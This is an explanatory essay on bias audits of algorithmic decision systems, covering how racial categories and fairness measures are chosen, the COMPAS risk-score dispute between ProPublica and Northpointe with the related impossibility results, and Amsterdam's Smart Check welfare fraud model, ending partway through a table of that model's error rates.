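# Who decides what counts as fair: racialised communities and bias audits of AI systems

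## What a bias audit measures and which choices it contains

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Ideally, someone independent of the developer carries it out. Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such systems to predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan, commit another offence, need treatment or claim money they have no right to. An auditor sorts the people into groups and compares the groups on a quantity called a fairness measure, such as the share of each group that the system wrongly flagged.

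The arithmetic in a bias audit is easy, but somebody first has to decide which groups to compare, on which measure, and how large a gap is tolerable. Different choices can change the verdict on the same system from fair to unfair. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2018) argued in *21 fairness definitions and their politics* that mathematical definitions of fairness carry values and politics. Much of the dispute about bias audits is therefore about who makes these choices, and whether the racialised communities that the audits should protect have any part in them.

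### Race categories and the people who draw them

A racialised community consists of people whom others and institutions assign to a race and treat differently as a result. The term emphasises this treatment rather than biology. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Racial discrimination, race and racism fact sheet* describes racialisation as the process by which societies "construct races as real, different and unequal", and lists accent, name, clothing and diet among the characteristics used in that process. According to Statistics Canada's *2026 Census Content Fact Sheets*, the agency now uses "racialized groups" when it communicates data on what Canadian law calls visible minorities.

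If societies make races, then someone, usually a state, chose the races listed in any dataset. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace the history of the American list. Until 1960 census interviewers decided a respondent's race; from then on respondents answered for themselves. A 1977 federal directive set five groups, which spread to companies and schools. A 1997 revision made Pacific Islanders a separate group, classed Hispanic as an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people give more than one answer. Because of these changes, someone who filled in forms over those decades could be recorded as a different race even though nothing about her had changed.

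Fairness researchers have chosen racial categories even more freely. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that the field's main conference published between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four named specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes, none of which exactly matched the US census. Only 13 of the 60 gave any reason for their choice. Some reasons were purely technical. For example, researchers used two groups because their algorithm could handle only two. One team had no sensitive data and used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset as a substitute. Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people, and each did so differently. The sample covers the field's first years, but Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found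 that researchers paid little attention to justifying categories or to how people end up in them.

It also matters who assigns a person's race. Hanna and colleagues, borrowing from the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguish the race a person ticks on a form, the race a stranger would assign her, and the race she believes strangers assign her. Perceived race is the better guide to discrimination in the street, because a police officer decides whom to stop based on what he sees. Self-described race suits the study of illness rates. Neither measure is fully reliable. People who lose a job or go to prison may later describe themselves as darker in surveys, so self-described race is partly a result of the inequality under study. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels perceived race in a huge collection of web images, accepted a picture as an example of a race only when three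 AI models all agreed with the caption, and agreement rates differed significantly between categories.

Merging racial groups can hide differences within them. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured these differences using 418,000 visits to one Boston emergency department, where patients could call themselves "Asian" or, more narrowly, Chinese, Indian or Korean. The study tested how well risk scores predicted outcomes such as admission to hospital for four broad groups and 26 narrow ones. In 9 of 12 comparisons, performance varied more between the narrow groups inside a broad group than between the four broad groups. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's records classify as White, got worse predictions than White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. An auditor who compared only the broad groups would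 have missed these differences. The study covers a single hospital, and only about a fifth of its patients gave a narrower group, so the particular gaps may not hold elsewhere.

Splitting also has a drawback, because small groups give noisy figures. In a group of ten, one person moves a rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara (2026) shows in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors who apply a fixed cut-off regardless of group size raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in larger ones.

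The noise causes the most difficulty where groups overlap, because single categories also work worst there. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of lawsuits that Black women brought against employers and lost. The women could not prove sex discrimination, since white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, since Black men had not. An audit that checks race and sex only separately can miss discrimination against Black women in the same way.

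Hanna and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which better categories would not resolve. The usual fairness formula treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, with a few interchangeable values, and the auditor equalises some statistic across them. But this attribute doesn't record how the groups came to differ, and that history is what racism consists of. They point to a survey of 13 American jurisdictions, nine of which had fed predictive policing systems with data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This problem is visible without comparing error rates, and equalising them would not fix it. They argue that researchers should study the effects of racism, starting from the viewpoint of the people it harms.

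In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) had made the related point that black and white are ranks in a hierarchy, not neutral labels. Their remedy was to let an algorithm derive race-like categories from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject this remedy because race does exist as a way people sort one another, and because readers would take any race-like category for race anyway.

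There is still a case for counting by race, and Hanna and colleagues do not claim otherwise. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that if an institution stops measuring altogether, bias in its systems becomes undetectable. An audit by race can find a gap, but explaining it requires someone to investigate how the data came about.

### One hundred claims and the complaints they give rise to

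Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. The developers trained the model to predict its target, whether an investigator would record fraud. The model scores each claim, and the office flags every claim that scores above a threshold. Suppose the office later investigates all 100 claims, including those it didn't flag. Fifty come from a racialised community (group A) and fifty from everyone else (group B).

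| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fraud recorded (true positives) | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Flagged, no fraud (false positives) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Not flagged, fraud recorded (false negatives) | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not flagged, no fraud (true negatives) | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All the common measures come out of these few numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
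|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group with recorded fraud | 20/50 = 40% | 14/50 = 28% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the office flags | 25/50 = 50% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate divided by the highest group's rate | 50/50 = 1.0 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| True positive rate | Flagged share of people with recorded fraud | 15/20 = 75% | 6/14 = 43% |
| False positive rate | Flagged share of people without fraud | 10/30 = 33% | 4/36 = 11% |
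| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 10/50 = 20% | 4/50 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the flagged | 10/25 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Predictive value | One minus the false discovery rate | 15/25 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |

A model is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the same observed rate of the outcome in every group. The model here gives only two scores, high and low. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers (5 of 25 in one group and 8 of 40 in the other) have recorded fraud, so the model is perfectly calibrated between them.

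An honest claimant in group A will still object, because investigators came to a third of the honest people in her group and only a ninth of those in group B. These figures are the false positive rates, the share of honest people in each group whom the system flags. Her neighbours might instead count needless investigations as a share of everyone in the group, honest or not. This false positive share is 20% in group A and 8% in group B. The ratio between the groups is then 2.5 rather than 3, because the false positive share also depends on the proportion of honest people in each group.

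The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system correctly identifies. In this example, the office catches three quarters of the fraudsters in group A but fewer than half of those in the other group. Group A's fraudsters can object to this difference, but they will get little sympathy. The objection is much stronger when the system provides something good, because a lower rate for one group then means that a larger share of its borrowers who would have repaid are refused loans, or that a larger share of its patients who need care do not get it.

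The office will point to the false discovery rate. Flags are wrong 40% of the time in every group, so an investigator has no reason to trust a flag more or less because of the claimant's group. Mitchell and colleagues observe more generally that measures which start from the real outcome fit the viewpoint of the people being assessed, while measures which start from the decision, such as calibration, fit the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction at that point.

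When a whole community complains that officials keep coming to its doors, the relevant measure is the selection rate. Equal selection rates across groups are called statistical parity. It can be calculated without knowing who really committed fraud, which is an advantage when the fraud records are suspect, but a weakness to anyone who believes that the groups do differ. The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as one number. In hiring, a low ratio is bad for the group, but here being flagged is a burden, so group B, with a ratio of 0.4, is better off.

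When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, no adjustment of the model can equalise all these measures at once. This is a mathematical result, so it applies beyond this example.

American law draws a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, whatever the intention. Removing race from the data does not necessarily prevent disparate treatment, because a postcode, surname or nationality can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that deciding which variables count as proxies is a normative and political judgement, and that developers now make it where once only judges did.

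### The steps of an audit and who decides at each

The operator of a system, such as a police force or a bank, sets its purpose, and whoever commissions an audit decides what the audit is for. Most fairness measures take the system's purpose as given, so anyone who rejects that purpose will reject the system however well it scores. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of courts that decide whether to detain people before trial. A measure can show whether detention falls equally on two groups, but not whether the court should have offered childcare, transport or a text message about the hearing instead.

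Developers usually choose the target, and they choose it from existing data. Nobody records crime as such, so they use re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol. Errors in the recorded outcome affect every measure that relies on it. If investigators had recorded five honest mistakes in group A as fraud, all of them in flagged claims, correcting the record would give group A 15 false positives among 35 honest people. Its false positive rate would rise from 33% to 43% and its false discovery rate from 40% to 60%, and the office would lose its best defence. Real outcome data are also incomplete in a way the example doesn't show, because offices seldom investigate the claims they did not flag, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

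Legislators partly determine which groups an audit compares through their lists of protected characteristics, and the clerks and agencies who designed the forms used to collect the data determine most of the rest. The institution that holds the records decides, within the limits of privacy law, whether to collect data on race. The Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* notes that institutions often have no such data; some then estimate race statistically, for example from names and addresses. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks that collecting the data poses both to individuals and to whole communities. Those communities rarely get to decide whether it is collected, which is odd given the risks.

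*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutions typically leave the choice of measure to data scientists. Legal requirements and habit strongly influence that choice, and *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of applying one measure to every group. Both teams tested whether lay people could do this work. Verheyden and colleagues gave an assessment tool to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most of them correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, though the researchers want checks on understanding before anyone relies on such judgements for weightier decisions. Luo and colleagues asked 18 people without AI training to build their own criteria for a credit model, in sessions of about 95 minutes with a researcher's help,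 and the resulting criteria varied. One participant constructed, in effect, a true positive rate for foreign workers who had once paid late, a group that no standard audit would have picked. Both studies were small and gave participants a lot of support, and neither shows what a particular racialised community would choose, but they make it hard to argue that only experts can choose.

The next choice is how large a gap between groups to accept. Luo and colleagues find no unified standard for this; many auditors borrow the threshold of 0.8 for the impact ratio from the American four-fifths rule for hiring. Where no regulator has set a number, the audit team or its client picks one.

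Whoever controls the audit report decides whether to publish it, and that control depends on who the auditor is. The operator or the vendor nearly always decides on the remedy. Publicity can prompt them to act. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that companies improved their face analysis systems after a public audit named them. But in *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on audits, also reviewed practice outside universities, and concluded that only some audits lead to any accountability.

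### Internal, independent and community-led audits

Birhane and colleagues count an examination as an audit only if the examiners are separate from the team that built the system, so a company can audit itself using a different team. They call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation it examines, which includes an outside consultancy that the organisation hires. Independent auditors have no such contract, and they include journalists, academics and campaign groups. Internal auditors get access to the system, but they typically work to limit the company's liability. Independent auditors can look for whatever harm concerns them, but they struggle to get the data and risk retaliation when they publish.

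In a community-led audit, the people who live with the system decide what to look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* reports from earlier research that everyday users can find harms that other audits overlook, so there is a practical argument for this approach as well as one from justice. Practitioners seem to partly agree. Participants in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of professionals' experience of AI bias, favoured audits by advisory groups that include people with lived experience. Such groups only advise, however, so someone else may still choose the measure.

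Running an audit is different from having power over the system. When institutions say they have "involved" a community, they can mean at least three levels of power, which differ in what happens if the community says no. An institution that informs people tells them what it has found or decided, without asking whether they agree. One that consults them asks for their views before deciding, but can go ahead even if they object. One that gives them a veto cannot go ahead without their agreement.

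According to Statistics Canada's *Improving data to reflect the ethnocultural diversity of Canada’s population*, the agency invited the general public and others in October 2022 to comment on the standard for "visible minority", an official race category. The final report contains recommendations on how to collect and analyse the data. This consultation let participants influence the category but gave them no way to block it.

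Vetoes can also differ in scope. If the claimants in group A had a veto over the choice of measure, they could make the welfare office publish its false positive rates, 33% against 11%, but the office could continue to flag claims as before. Only a veto over the use of the model would let them stop this. Someone has to hold either kind of veto, and fifty people who ticked the same box on a form may well disagree about what they want.

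## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that American officials use to help decide who goes free before trial, how severe a sentence should be and who gets parole. Its developer, Northpointe, has called itself equivant since 2017. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that concluded the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied it. The two organisations reached opposite conclusions about the same people and scores because they compared racial groups on different fairness measures.

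### Two verdicts from one county's records

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, when the county mainly uses COMPAS, and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They believed they had the full two years of information for 7,214 people. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters counted both medium and high scores as flags because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores.

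| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants. Its mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. Raising the threshold, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the gap. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about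 three to one.

Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for each group. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, checked the scores one by one and found them calibrated between Black and white defendants. ProPublica had also published the predictive values, so the dispute was not really about the figures.

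ProPublica's data contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had kept people in the sample if two years had passed since their score, or if they had a new arrest within two years. Anyone scored after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the sample only through a new arrest, and 998 people did. Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45% to 36%. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates depend only on people with no new arrest and so do not change, and the true positive rates hardly change.

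The correction lowers the tool's predictive value from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so nearly half of all flags were wrong. Base rates also fall, to 43% and 30% respectively, but they remain unequal, and the mathematical conflict between fairness measures depends on that inequality.

### Why equal predictive value pushes false positive rates apart

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates ProPublica criticised follows from the equal predictive value Northpointe defended, when Black and white defendants have different recorded rates of reoffending. The proof uses only the definitions of these measures.

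Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, so that pN people have the outcome. The tool correctly flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them, which gives TPR × pN true positives. Predictive value, PPV, is the correct share of all flags. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, FPR, divide this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. N cancels:

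FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups share the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal. The false positive rate then has to rise with the base rate. Here is the arithmetic for two groups of 1,000, with PPV and TPR at 70% in both:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
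| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of the people in each group who will reoffend. But people in group 1 who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group 2, because group 1 has more wrong flags and fewer people who will not reoffend.

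Under the identity, two groups can have equal predictive values and equal error rates only if their base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly, in which case PPV is 100% and both false positive rates are zero. Chouldechova discusses the options for all other cases. One option is to keep predictive values equal and lower group 1's false positive rate to 12.9%, but its true positive rate would then have to fall from 70% to 30%, and the tool would miss 350 of the 500 people with the outcome instead of 150. Her own calculation for Black defendants in Broward County gives almost the same result. Another option is to let predictive values differ. If both groups had a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, group 2 would have 210 wrong flags and 210 correct ones, so a flag would be right 50% of the time in group 2 and 70% in group 1. Chouldechova thinks unequal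 predictive values may be the best choice in at least some cases, and notes that separate thresholds for each race are one way to implement this option.

However, the difference in base rates explains only part of the Broward gap. In ProPublica's original counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. In the identity, the base rate factor contributes a ratio of 1.63, and the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants lowers this to about 1.4. The rest comes from the true positive rate, because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white ones. With equal true positive rates, the gap would have been much smaller, though these figures don't show whether any tool could have achieved this with the same information.

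Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 20%, one in five has the outcome.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
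- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. The theorem is that all three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

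The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict, as did the city of Amsterdam with its welfare fraud model. Returning the decision to judges may also create other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a 2019 study by Albright, who found that judges overrode risk-based recommendations against cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

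### Arguments for calibration, error rates and a single threshold

If a court cannot equalise every fairness measure across groups, it needs a reason to prefer one. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this conflict is not a real dilemma, because at most one of the measures, calibration, is necessary for an algorithm to be fair.

In Hedden's thought experiment, everyone is randomly given a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads if the label is above 50%. It doesn't use the room, so it can hardly be unfair to anyone because of their room. Suppose room A contains 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, ten people in each room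 get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the algorithm misses 10% of the heads in A and 40% in B. Predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on, is 75% in A and 60% in B. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration is met. The others fail simply because room A's coins are easier to predict.

Hedden's argument works logically, because one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require the criterion. He admits that the rooms in his example differ from races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and the room has no effect on the coin. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Given these concessions, the argument establishes little about COMPAS in particular. In a reply summarised at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics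 maintain that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further worry from the philosopher Grant, that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable person from a poor neighbourhood has trouble showing that she is reliable, whereas everybody in the coin example carries an accurate label.

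Calibration is also a weak guarantee. In the example with two groups of 1,000, a score that gave everyone in group 1 a 50% risk and everyone in group 2 a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated, even though it used no information about a person except their group. Hedden does not claim that calibration is sufficient, but a court that checked only calibration would have to accept this score.

Calibration is known to hold only between the groups that someone has checked. In the Broward data, 61% of men with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a high score indicated a different risk for each sex. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but according to ProPublica the county did not use it. The philosopher Hu, whose argument is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that unless a score is perfectly accurate, it cannot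 be calibrated across all the groups a person belongs to, so it does not mean the same thing whatever her group. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. The impossibility result therefore applies only if one requires full calibration or something close to it.

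Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a case for comparing error rates. She argues that predictive value helps an official decide what to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness mostly concerns what the official does. People do not always act on what they think most likely. A doctor who thinks it very unlikely that a baby has rabies will still treat her, because a missed case is fatal. A difference in predictive value also does not show which group is disadvantaged. If an exam gives good marks to men who have not studied, a good mark is weaker evidence of knowledge for men than for women, but men as a group have hardly been wronged.

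Hellman cares more about how a tool balances its two kinds of mistake. Criminal courts accept that many guilty people will go free so that few innocent people go to prison, and applying that principle only to white defendants would be outrageous. She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%), which looks like such a double standard.

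Hellman does not treat this appearance as conclusive, though, because a court can apply one standard of evidence to everybody and still produce different ratios if the evidence against one group is stronger on average. She takes the gap as a reason for suspicion, to be followed by checking whether the data are accurate and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. A parole board would compound an injustice if it held prisoners longer because they had been abused as children, even if such abuse does predict reoffending. Her view is closer to Hedden's than the labels suggest, since both treat unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness rather than as unfairness itself. Her preferred remedy is better prediction, if necessary by letting the model take race into account. Housing instability, for instance, might predict new offences better for white defendants than for Black ones,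 and a model without information about race has to give it the same weight for both.

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors defend the simpler rule of estimating risk as well as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. As Hedden presents their view, the least risky Black person the tool flags should be exactly as risky as the least risky white person it flags. Error rates will still differ, as they do between the two rooms, because they depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold. To equalise them, a court might have to jail a white defendant with a 45% risk and release a Black defendant with a 55% risk. Co-author Sharad Goel went further in the abstract of a talk posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, warning that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

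When a released defendant commits another crime, the victim often belongs to his own community. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would therefore weigh a tool's costs and benefits for a racial minority as a whole, including people who never get a score. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people the tool scores. Residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood might well disagree about this, since some will have relatives in jail and some will have been burgled.

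A single threshold treats equal risks equally only if a mistake harms everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Long's argument that the harm may be unequal, since excessive bail does more damage to people with less money, and that fairness could then require a different threshold for each group. Someone also has to decide where to set a single threshold, because no theorem determines where it should be.

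Green and Hu replied in 2018 that the argument is about the wrong thing, and that to call a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green argues that reforming the decision that uses the score removes the conflict. A formula from Chouldechova helps to test this. If flagged defendants get a harsher penalty than everyone else, then among people with no new arrest, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, then at the Broward rates Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days there than their white counterparts. If it meant five more days, the difference would be about one day. If it brought no penalty, there would be no difference, even though every error rate would be unchanged.

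So Green is right that the stakes of the conflict depend on policy. But the fairness measures would still conflict under a different policy, and the objection could come from different people. American federal courts use another risk score partly to direct help to people under supervision. If COMPAS were used that way and places were scarce, a false positive would be a small benefit to the defendant, and the objection would come from the 48% of rearrested white defendants who had missed out on help because of their low scores. Also, some defendants are dangerous, and as long as courts detain anyone based on a prediction, they must choose which mistakes to risk.

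### What a new arrest measures

All of these figures treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova points out that, according to the FBI, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people in the "no new arrest" rows may have offended without getting caught. An arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police patrol.

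Suppose that 600 people in each group of 1,000 commit another offence, but the police catch 500 of them in group 1 and 300 in group 2. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. In this extreme case, the difference in policing alone produces the conflict between the measures. A score calibrated to arrests would on average rate group 1 as much riskier, which would correctly reflect its higher arrest rate but misrepresent how often its members reoffend compared with group 2.

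This damages the case for calibration most. Hedden's coins are labelled with their true chances, while a COMPAS score reflects the chance of an arrest, and the relationship between arrest and offending could differ by race. A single threshold has the same weakness, since a 50% risk of arrest may correspond to less actual offending in a heavily policed group. False positive rates are also affected. If white offenders are arrested less often for their crimes, some of the white "false positives" were correct predictions, and the true gap is probably larger than the one ProPublica reported. If the police neglect crimes in Black neighbourhoods, the true gap could be smaller. Hellman's position holds up best when the data are bad, because she treats the gap in false positive rates as a reason to investigate the records rather than as a final judgement on fairness. Green's proposal hardly depends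 on the records.

The COMPAS data cannot show how much of the recorded difference comes from policing and how much from offending. Mayson (2019) treats the two as separate possible sources of the disparity and, as Hellman reports, recommends that tools predict only arrests for serious violent crime, which are more reliable than arrests in general. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, but it did not close the gap. ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, about the same ratio as before. Because violent rearrests are rarer, predictive value fell to 21% and 17% respectively, which means that roughly four out of five people flagged for violence had no new arrest for it. American hospitals had a related problem when they used the cost of care as a measure of the need for it.

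### Who chose the measures, and who uses COMPAS now

Northpointe chose the target, and ProPublica took the two-year period from the company's guide. ProPublica's comparison of error rates came from a 2006 study of a Salvation Army work-release programme. Northpointe's side drew on educational and psychological testing, where calibration is a standard check for bias. Hamilton (2019) classes each side's choice of measure as a rhetorical strategy, which seems reasonable because each had access to the other's figures.

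The reporters used the race that the sheriff's office had recorded for each defendant, so the office had already decided the groups. Most of the later argument compared only Black and white people. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reanalysed the same data and found evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, who were missing from both sides' headline figures.

Defendants supplied much of the information behind the scores but had no visible part in any of these choices. ProPublica's account of its method includes no step at which defendants, or Black residents of Broward County, said which kind of mistake mattered most to them. Defendants also could not inspect the tool. ProPublica reported that Northpointe kept its calculations secret and that the scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The company, by then called equivant,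 later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Defendants would have had no way of knowing which of their answers counted.

COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a tool that many American states and localities use for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The entry does not name them, so it does not establish whether Broward County still uses COMPAS or whether any court changed its practice because of the dispute. The effect on research is much easier to trace. Barenstein calls the Broward records perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness, and for three years researchers tested their definitions of fairness on it without noticing that it wrongly included 998 people.

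## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the citizens' council that opposed it

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should look into. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Amsterdam had chosen a fairness measure before the model went live, explained its choice, and tested for bias. It also asked a council of welfare claimants for its opinion of the plan, whereas nobody in the COMPAS dispute asked defendants which mistakes mattered most to them. The council told the city to stop, but the city changed some details and carried on for another 20 months.

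### How Smart Check selected applications

Amsterdam began work on the model in 2019, the year a scandal over childcare benefits broke in the Netherlands. The national government, using an algorithm that drew up risk profiles, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that they could do better. They hoped to carry out fewer investigations, find something wrong in a higher proportion of them, and save €2.4 million a year. The article comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them several versions of the model and data on its results.

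Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed the doubtful ones to investigators. Smart Check would take over that first screening. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

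When the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit her home unannounced, and her money could be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, in which case the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

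The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. First, the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Second, more than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of claimants. The model was therefore trained on people whom caseworkers already suspected.

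### Which group the errors fell on

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the other four.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
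| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |

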